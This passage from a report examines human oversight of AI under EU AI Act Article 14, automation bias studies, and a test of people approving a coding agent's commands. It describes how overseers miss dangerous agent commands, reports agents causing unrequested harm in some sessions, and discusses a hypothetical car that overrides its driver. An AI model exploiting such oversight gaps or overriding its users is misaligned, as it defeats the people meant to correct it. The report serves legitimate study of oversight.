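- (c) to interpret the output correctly
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

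In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first three requirements mostly concern epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. The clause on automation bias also touches on self-control. None of the five deals with fitting intentions, so a system can meet them all even if its overseer has every reason to approve its output without scrutiny.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

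The two-person requirement is the only provision in the article that specifies how many people must be involved, and the only one that requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a match. It protects people only if the two checks are separate. If the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match, the second check may add very little.

A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Double verification isn't required in these fields if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

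### What the deployer must add

Article 14 addresses the design of the product, but a well-designed product is little use without a competent person overseeing it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a recruiter who needs a director's permission to overrule the software may stop asking for it.

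The AI Act does not define competence or name a qualification, hours of training or test for the person who oversees a benefits system. German law requires a technical supervisor to have an engineering qualification and the supervisor's helpers to pass a practical test. The AI Act also lets deployers organise their own resources, so they decide how many overseers to employ.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams asked about oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to disagree with the system's output.

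Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Those instructions could set a numerical limit, such as no more than 20 applications an hour for each overseer, and a deployer that ignored the limit would risk breaching the article. But few providers will want to advertise how much human time their product needs, because they sell it as a way to save time.

### The words that decide its force

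"Effectively" is the most demanding word in Article 14, but the Act does not define it. A provider would struggle to argue that people can oversee its system effectively if its own tests showed that recruiters missed nine out of ten errors planted in the rankings. If they missed four out of ten, an authority would have no figure to cite against the provider.

By contrast, "enabled" suggests a narrower duty. The provider must deliver a system that lets a person notice a fault and override the output, but doesn't have to ensure that the person does so.

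The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities. It sensibly means that recruitment software doesn't need the kind of emergency stop that a factory robot does. A provider might also use the phrase to argue that explaining each score would cost too much for a cheap product. One could reply that paragraph 3 ties oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and doesn't mention price.

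A "safe state" is harder to picture for software that makes recommendations than for a robot arm. As with stationary robotaxis, whether a stop is safe depends on what happens next. If a recruitment system stops after ranking 400 of 1,000 applicants and the employer interviews the best of those 400, the other 600 lose their chance. The safe state would be one in which the employer rejects nobody until all 1,000 have had the same assessment. In a benefits office, even waiting may do harm, because claimants go without money while the system is down.

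Regulation 157 deals with similar problems in figures.

| Subject | Regulation 157 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting the person | Signal at once, stronger after four seconds at the latest | No alert prescribed |
| Time to respond | Car normally drives on for at least ten seconds | No time given |
| Checking the person | Two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds | Person must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
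| Detecting hazards | Range of 46 m to 150 m, depending on top speed | No detection rate for system or overseer |
| Number of people | One driver per car | No level set, except two for certain biometric matches |
| If nobody acts | Car stops by itself | No automatic stop prescribed |

Some of the difference is unavoidable. Regulation 157 covers one kind of machine on one kind of road, while the Act covers both systems that mark exams and systems that help run power grids. No single response time could suit both. That explains why the numbers aren't in the Act itself, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the rules for each kind of system.

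### Does anyone have to intervene?

Article 14 gives overseers the means to intervene but does not oblige them to do so. Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the article's purpose, refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A caseworker who knowingly accepts a wrong recommendation may breach administrative law or an employment contract, but does not breach Article 14. German traffic law, by contrast, requires Level 3 drivers to take over when a fault is obvious.

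Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

That duty falls on the organisation and concerns the system as a whole. If a recruiter notices that the software marks down everyone with a career gap, the employer must act and may have to stop using the product. A single inexplicable rejection is less likely to trigger the duty, though most errors will come to light that way.

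### A recruitment system, on paper and in use

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job, and the software ranks them and recommends the top 50 for interview. One recruiter oversees the software.

| Ability | What would satisfy it on paper | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | A manual says the software reads foreign CVs less reliably, and a dashboard shows the daily rejection rate | The overall rate looks normal while 12 applicants with foreign degrees all rank near the bottom |
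| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A training module and a reminder on the screen | The recruiter can recite the warning and still agrees with every ranking |
| (c) Interpret the output | A note explains that a score of 62 compares applicants and doesn't predict job performance, with the main reasons listed | The reasons sound plausible but played little part in the score |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | A button moves any applicant onto the shortlist | The recruiter never opens the files below rank 50 |
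| (e) Intervene or stop | A button pauses the ranking and holds back unsent rejections | The recruiter spots the fault after the rejections have gone out |

The failure under (d) is probably the most common, because the screen layout encourages it. A recruiter who studies only the 50 recommended applicants can catch a weak candidate whom the software overrated, but won't see a strong candidate ranked 640th and so won't override that ranking, even though the override button works.

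If the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications in one eight-hour day, each gets about 29 seconds. Spending three minutes on each would take 50 hours, and Article 14 permits either pace.

The recruiter could instead read a random sample of the rejected applications. Suppose the software wrongly rejected 20 of the 950. A sample of 50 would include about one of them on average, but about a third of such samples would include none. The recruiter would also have to recognise any mistake in the sample. Sampling is good at finding frequent errors, but does much less for the individual applicant at rank 640. It also gives the employer some evidence of how the system performs, which an override button alone does not.

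McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that giving the overseer a substantive role takes a small effort up front and saves much more later. In this example, it takes 50 hours instead of eight, which may not seem small to an employer who bought the software to save those hours.

### How demanding is the article?

*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which discussed the Commission's proposal for Article 14, called effective oversight "a rather strong and non-negotiable position" and said the article had taken the best elements of earlier thinking on human control. The proposal would have required overseers to fully understand a system. The adopted text requires that they be able to "properly" understand its "relevant" capacities and limitations, which is more realistic but gives providers more discretion.

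Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the Act addresses overseers' competence but offers little guidance on how to make oversight effective, and considered developers' obligations underdefined. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal newsletter In Principle, similarly argues that the Act clearly calls for oversight in its aims but is less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

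Two papers from 2026 agree that having a person in the process is not enough, but they draw different conclusions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The natural reading of Article 22 is that a human must take part in each decision. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to step in but need not take part in every decision. The paper argues that this can protect people better than a perfunctory signature on every file. On this view, a company can fail to provide "effective" oversight even if a human signs everything.

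*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system. It argues that when overseers start to agree automatically, the clause on automation bias is failing in a way that the law "anticipates and cannot prevent". The paper therefore turns to financial commitments that depend on outcomes, and argues that whether anyone can certify the ability to oversee at all depends on how much money a court will enforce.

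Some practitioners distinguish less sharply between the two laws. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when they plan oversight. That is a reasonable starting point, but an employer that copied its GDPR procedure and added a signature to each rejection could still fall short of Article 14.

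The demanding reading fits the wording of paragraph 1 better, since "effectively" would add nothing if a working override button were enough, but it is harder to enforce. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) is about this difficulty. Until courts rule or authorities agree on a test, companies will be tempted to design for the easier reading.

### Which systems it reaches, and why cars are different

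Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some qualify because of their use in fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, essential services and policing. Others are safety components of regulated products, or are themselves regulated products.

Article 14 does not apply to a general-purpose model itself, such as one that powers a chatbot, but it does apply to a high-risk system built on one. An employer that creates an agent to sift CVs can become a provider, according to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report. The employer would then have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26.

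A high-risk AI system stays high-risk even if a person is in charge of it. According to the blog, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect" on classification. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a recruitment ranking tool, which stays high-risk even if an HR manager signs off the final hire. Otherwise a company could avoid the oversight rules by appointing someone who didn't actually oversee the system.

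Article 14 does not directly bind manufacturers of type-approved vehicles, which are largely outside the Act. EU law on vehicle approval is listed in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2) only a handful of the Act's provisions, not including Article 14, apply to AI in Section B products. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain later rules on AI safety components in vehicles, so Article 14 can still influence the rules for a Level 3 car.

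The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept this arrangement. Known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it left Articles 14 and 26 untouched, and it made three changes around them that matter here:

- The provisions linking the Act to vehicle law and other sectoral laws have applied since 27 July 2026.
- A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products, including vehicles, to check them against Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker could therefore test a system against Article 14 before any vehicle law incorporates it.
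- Machinery moved to Section B too. The Commission must write requirements for AI into machinery law that "ensure" the Act's relevant requirements "are reflected", which is a firmer instruction than taking them into account.

If vehicle law copied Article 14 word for word, little would change for drivers on a motorway, because Regulation 157 is already more precise on most points. The two could conflict on one point, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system's output "in any particular situation", while Regulation 157 lets a car suppress the driver's steering if it would cause a crash. Article 14's qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" would probably allow this exception.

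The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit how Article 14 applies to some products that remain in Section A, if the laws specific to those products protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products.

### Later dates and a draft standard

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons for the delay were the lack of standards and national authorities.

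Many systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2028 that never had to meet Article 14, if the provider first sold that model in November 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so the caseworker in the benefits office may have to wait almost four more years for a system that complies.

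The new EU Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner, as member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points to its rules on disclosure and on presuming a defect when proof is too difficult. But the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it would do little for a rejected job applicant.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical detail, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

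The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards institute, includes several subjects missing from Article 14:

- a "reaction timeframe"
- overload and conflict
- testing for automation bias
- mechanisms to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

A clause on reaction time may require the provider to work out a figure for each risk instead of setting one itself, which would resemble the safety case in the new UN vehicle rules. Testing for automation bias could matter more, since Article 14 itself requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

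The public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The next step may be quick, because exceptional measures allow key AI standards to be published without a formal vote if the enquiry is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Small groups of already active experts finish the drafting, which saves time but means fewer people decide what "effective" means for millions of job applicants. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

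The Commission has also not yet issued guidelines on Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk, and leave the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. The Commission had planned those for 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Omnibus now expressly requires guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14, but sets no deadline. They won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

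### When the system acts faster than anyone can review

All these rules are easier to apply to software that recommends than to an AI agent, which takes a series of actions by itself. Suppose a recruitment agent reads 1,800 applications an hour, sends rejections and books interviews. A person who needs three minutes for each application can review 20 an hour, so it would take 90 people to check them all at the agent's pace.

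Under the interpretation of Article 14 in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, an overseer can intervene without being involved in every decision, so a fast agent is not automatically unlawful. An employer using one would still need someone monitoring it who can notice when it is going wrong and act in time.

A stop button is weak protection when an agent processes 30 applications a minute, because an overseer who takes ten minutes to notice a fault has let through another 300. The power to reverse outputs under Article 14(4)(d) matters more in that case than the power to stop the system. It works best if the agent holds its rejections for a day before sending them, which does applicants little harm and gives a person time to look for a pattern in the rejections.

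The draft standard seems to recognise the problem. DIN lists a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", and separate clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. Reviewing decisions afterwards may not be enough on its own, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use.

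Little else in EU law addresses agents so far. According to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the Commission's draft guidelines address them when explaining which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes showing which technologies a certification body is qualified to assess.

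Some actions can't be undone. An agent that wrongly rejects an applicant can send an apology and an invitation, but it can't make a future manager forget the applicant's medical history after emailing it to them. The person overseeing the agent has to approve such actions beforehand, however much this slows the agent down. Paragraph 3 gives authorities a basis for insisting on this, because it requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy as well as its risks.

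## Do human overseers notice and correct a system's errors?

Having a person approve an agent's irreversible actions protects people only if the approver spots the harmful ones. Similarly, letting a recruiter overrule a ranking or a caseworker reverse a refusal helps only if they notice the system's mistakes. Several studies have measured how often people in such roles correct these mistakes. In a 2026 test, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, but staff at an American child-protection hotline almost fully compensated for one kind of wrong score.

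Most legislators have required human oversight without waiting for such measurements. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from a machine's advice, and the more demanding ones call for meaningful human involvement. All are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

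### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias produces errors of omission and commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission if they miss a problem because the software did not flag it and they never opened the file. They make an error of commission if they refuse a claim because of a low score, even though the payslips in the file show that the claimant qualifies.

People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would help them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the task affects which tendency people show. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, for instance among pilots reading instruments, where a right answer exists and can be found. They have found aversion mostly in forecasting, such as predicting which students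 will do well.

Recruiters predict whether an applicant will be good at the job. They cannot check that prediction when they make it, and they never learn how the people they rejected would have done.

An overseer also needs a source of information besides the machine. If the screen shows only a score and a summary written by the same software, a caseworker can check whether the two agree, but not whether either fits the claimant. Time pressure and complicated tasks make this worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which both increased people's reliance on the machine.

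Disagreeing with a system is also personally riskier than accepting its recommendation. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a recommendation bears the blame alone, while the blame for accepting a wrong one also falls on the software and whoever bought it.

### The price of disagreeing in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions. About a third of them were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most kinds of help, and they had no right of appeal. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once.

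It is hard to believe that the override rate was low because the software was nearly always right. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work, and that 80% wanted the system changed.

Working conditions are a better explanation. Each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and in December 2014 the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept it, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override.

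The ministry's training materials did not help much either. They allowed counsellors to change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This encouraged counsellors to suspect the unemployed person of gaming the questions, but hardly to question the scoring.

However, the 0.58% understates how much influence the staff had, because they also decided how to enter each answer. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so when people named it, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The software did not log these choices as overrides, and they did not necessarily help the person.

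Practice also varied by office. In many, the computer's result was effectively final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as well as to the limits of human thinking. The software was a simple points system, much cruder than current AI, but a better model would not have given the counsellors more time or made it less risky for them to override the result.

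### Warned, and influenced all the same

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had no supervisors or paperwork. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

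About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system considered gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, while the "fair" system ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

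The warning did not make the professionals more careful, and they followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

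Yet the overseers often rejected the system's advice. Even when the grades differed by two points, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned considerably more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. These overseers rejected nearly half of the system's clear recommendations but still let its prejudice through, because they did not single out the prejudiced recommendations.

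In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals described putting their company's interests before their own view of fairness when making decisions at work. This is a gap in what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The professionals also wanted guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, though participants had only a few euros at stake. The AI systems were also simple statistical models, trained on data from 528 people, which displayed their reasons as plus and minus signs. A current language model could write a fluent defence of a biased ranking. This might make overseers more likely to notice the bias or more likely to accept it, and the experiment does not show which.

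### Overseers who had their own information

The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

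For some time the tool wrongly read certain entries in the county's databases as zero, so it displayed scores that were too low or too high. Many of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using data on 11,802 referrals.

The workers compensated well for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score was high enough to make an investigation mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The outcomes suggest that the workers chose well. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with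 15% of the rest.

They did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of these false flags, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made little visible difference to their decisions.

This asymmetry has two plausible explanations. A worker who opens the record can find family history that the tool overlooked, but it is harder to establish that a family is safe. Dismissing a report about a child who later comes to harm is also a far worse mistake than ordering an unnecessary visit.

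Perhaps most importantly, the workers could correct a score without noticing that it was wrong. They knew what the caller had reported, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The score was one piece of evidence among several, so a wrong score did limited damage. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But the workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

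This was a field study, so nobody assigned wrong scores at random. A score counts as "wrong" if it differs from the tool's corrected calculation, which can also be inaccurate for a family. The tool was a statistical model trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014. The findings provide little evidence about people who oversee a system that can do the whole job better than they can.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

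Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence about whether users notice errors, because most of the commands are harmless and should be approved. Testing what users miss requires showing them commands they should refuse.

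Anthropic tested whether people overseeing an AI agent would refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check that reviews each command before the agent runs it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

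Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point, to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check had let through, and mostly overlooked the same ones it did. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, they should have caught about 16.

A developer whose own database is at risk may check more carefully than a paid tester. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison. In its data from real use, the automated check also did better than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.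 However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Many users had already given up some of their power to intervene. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts work. Some of those plans were presumably not what the user wanted, so this is not a rate of detected errors. But it suggests that people read a proposal when it arrives only once, is written in language they can follow, and concerns something they care about.

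### When errors become rare

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called ironies of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice people get, and the cases left for them are the hardest. Green applies this argument to government algorithms. The argument applies more strongly to today's AI than to the Polish points system, because today's AI is right much more often.

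A reviewer who reads 20 files an hour, eight hours a day, gets through 160 files a day. If the system is wrong in one case in ten, the reviewer encounters 16 errors a day and has good reason to keep looking. If it is wrong in one case in 1,000, an error appears about every six working days, and without feedback the reviewer may never learn of it.

A careful overseer can even make an accurate system worse. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of these that the overseer puts right, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

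p × d > (1 − p) × f

In a hypothetical example, a fairly good overseer might correct 80% of the system's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct outputs.

| System's error rate | Errors corrected in 10,000 cases | Errors added in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 |

When the system's error rate is below about 6%, the overseer does more harm than good, even though their skill has not declined.

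This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If an agent is about to delete a company's customer records, wrongly blocking the command wastes a minute, while wrongly approving it might ruin the company. Having a person check each command can then be worthwhile even if only one in 10,000 is dangerous, provided that the person is still paying attention when it comes. In the hiring example, the two kinds of error are closer in harm, because a recruiter who wrongly promotes one applicant usually displaces another.

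Overseers' skills may also fade. The Allegheny workers knew how to assess a report without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well, but could not tell from their data. An employer that wants its overseers to keep this ability may have to let them decide some cases unaided, which takes longer.

### Which remedies work

*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends training, expertise, appropriate intentions, explainable decisions and a clear interface. The recommendations are all sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

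In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning did not stop the generic system's bias from affecting people's choices. The research that Green reviews gives little reason to think that training people about automation bias will remove it. This is a difficulty for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Training in the underlying job looks more promising because the Allegheny workers had it, but that study could not separate its effect from the effects of time and access to records.

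Explanations seem to affect trust more reliably than they affect accuracy. The professionals in Germany and Italy could see on the screen that the generic system gave an applicant a better grade for being a man. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not whether its output was correct. They also cite a success, in which Reddit users followed a community's rules better after reading why moderators had removed a post. The Reddit users learned from the explanation what to do next. An overseer has the harder job of deciding whether the explanation is true, and needs something to check it against.

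The effect of accountability depends on which decisions people have to justify. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that accountability can reduce automation bias. In Poland, however, counsellors had to justify disagreeing with the computer but never agreeing with it, which favoured agreement. To avoid this, an employer could ask overseers for their reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not they had accepted the recommendation.

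Overseers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Of the remedies in Green's review, this one addresses the problem most directly, because people have to examine the case itself instead of starting from the machine's answer. But it takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so an office might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping somebody's benefits.

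The largest measured improvements came from changing the system. In the hiring and lending experiment, taking gender out of the model removed the gender bias from people's choices, which the warning had not done. In the coding test, the automated check stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Such a check can also make the human role more manageable. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so users get fewer requests, and those they get are more likely to matter. Anthropic gives no figure for how well users judge these requests.

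### What the overseers had to go on

| Setting | What the overseer could check | What it took to disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | A short interview and the person's record | Written justification, logged by the software | 0.58% of profiles changed |
| Hiring and lending experiment | The applicant details that the AI had graded | Choosing the other applicant | Biased grades shifted choices |
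| Coding agent test | The text of the command | Refusing the request | 13.6% of dangerous commands refused |
| Child-protection hotline | The caller's report and the original records | Supervisor's approval at the highest scores | Low scores largely made up for, 43% of false flags rejected |

Disagreeing with the system was easiest in the two experiments, yet people still let through most of the dangerous commands and much of the bias. The hotline workers did better, although they sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override the tool. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but an easy override is evidently not enough. Unlike the participants in the experiments, the hotline workers had their own information, enough time to use it, and experience of deciding without the tool.

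A benefits office could provide the same conditions. The caseworker would need the claimant's documents as well as the score, enough time to read them, and regular reports on how earlier decisions turned out, such as the results of appeals. A person can't review every command this carefully when an agent runs hundreds a day. An automated check can screen the routine commands, and it is better for the person to focus on the plan and the few irreversible actions.

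## How can real control be told apart from a formal power to intervene?

Polish job-centre counsellors and Allegheny County's hotline workers were allowed to overrule a computer, but only the hotline workers did so often. An authority that approves such systems needs a way to tell these cases apart, preferably before anyone is harmed. Philosophers have studied a closely related question, which first arose over weapons.

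In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without settling what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that they also meant to apply to self-driving cars. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything.

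### Tracking and tracing

Their theory sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or the facts were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false.

A system can produce the right results without tracking the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The Cruise car in San Francisco arguably failed in a similar way, because it responded to its own classification of the impact rather than to the woman underneath.

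The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Drunk drivers, for example, may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With a complex machine, responsibility may trace back to somebody else, such as an engineer.

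The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Nobody meets it if a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave them for the commander to deal with, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The same could happen with a Level 3 car if the manufacturer knows from its trials that some people take over badly, while the driver has the legal duty to take over but has never heard of the trials.

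Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe an overseer, while tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, including the people who built the machine and wrote its rules. Meaningful control in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons matter. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) criticises it as ambiguous and hard to square with the view that some reasons apply to everyone. On that view, a child in the road is a reason to brake, whoever is driving and whatever they want.

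### A crash with a working brake pedal

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the theory to cars that switch between human and automated driving. It ranks reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. The wish to steer left is a "proximal" reason, the wish to get home safely is more "distal", and the purposes behind traffic law are more distal still.

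In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and its driver died in the crash. The override worked, and the driver could have stopped the car by braking in time, so he had control in the ordinary engineering sense. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this wasn't enough, because the car responded only to his proximal (immediate) reasons. It was not designed to detect that leaving the controls alone for a long time conflicted with his wish to arrive alive. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to respond to its warnings.

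More automation can therefore give people more control. The automatic stop in Regulation 157, for example, does what a sleeping driver would want if awake.

The same reasoning can also support a car overriding its driver. In an invented story, a man called John drives past a crash and doesn't want to stop. His car disconnects the steering and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. It puts the legal duty to rescue, a more distal reason, ahead of his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend this policy, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. But many people would find it odd to say that John's car is under human control when John, the only person in it, can't make it do anything.

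### Authority without ability

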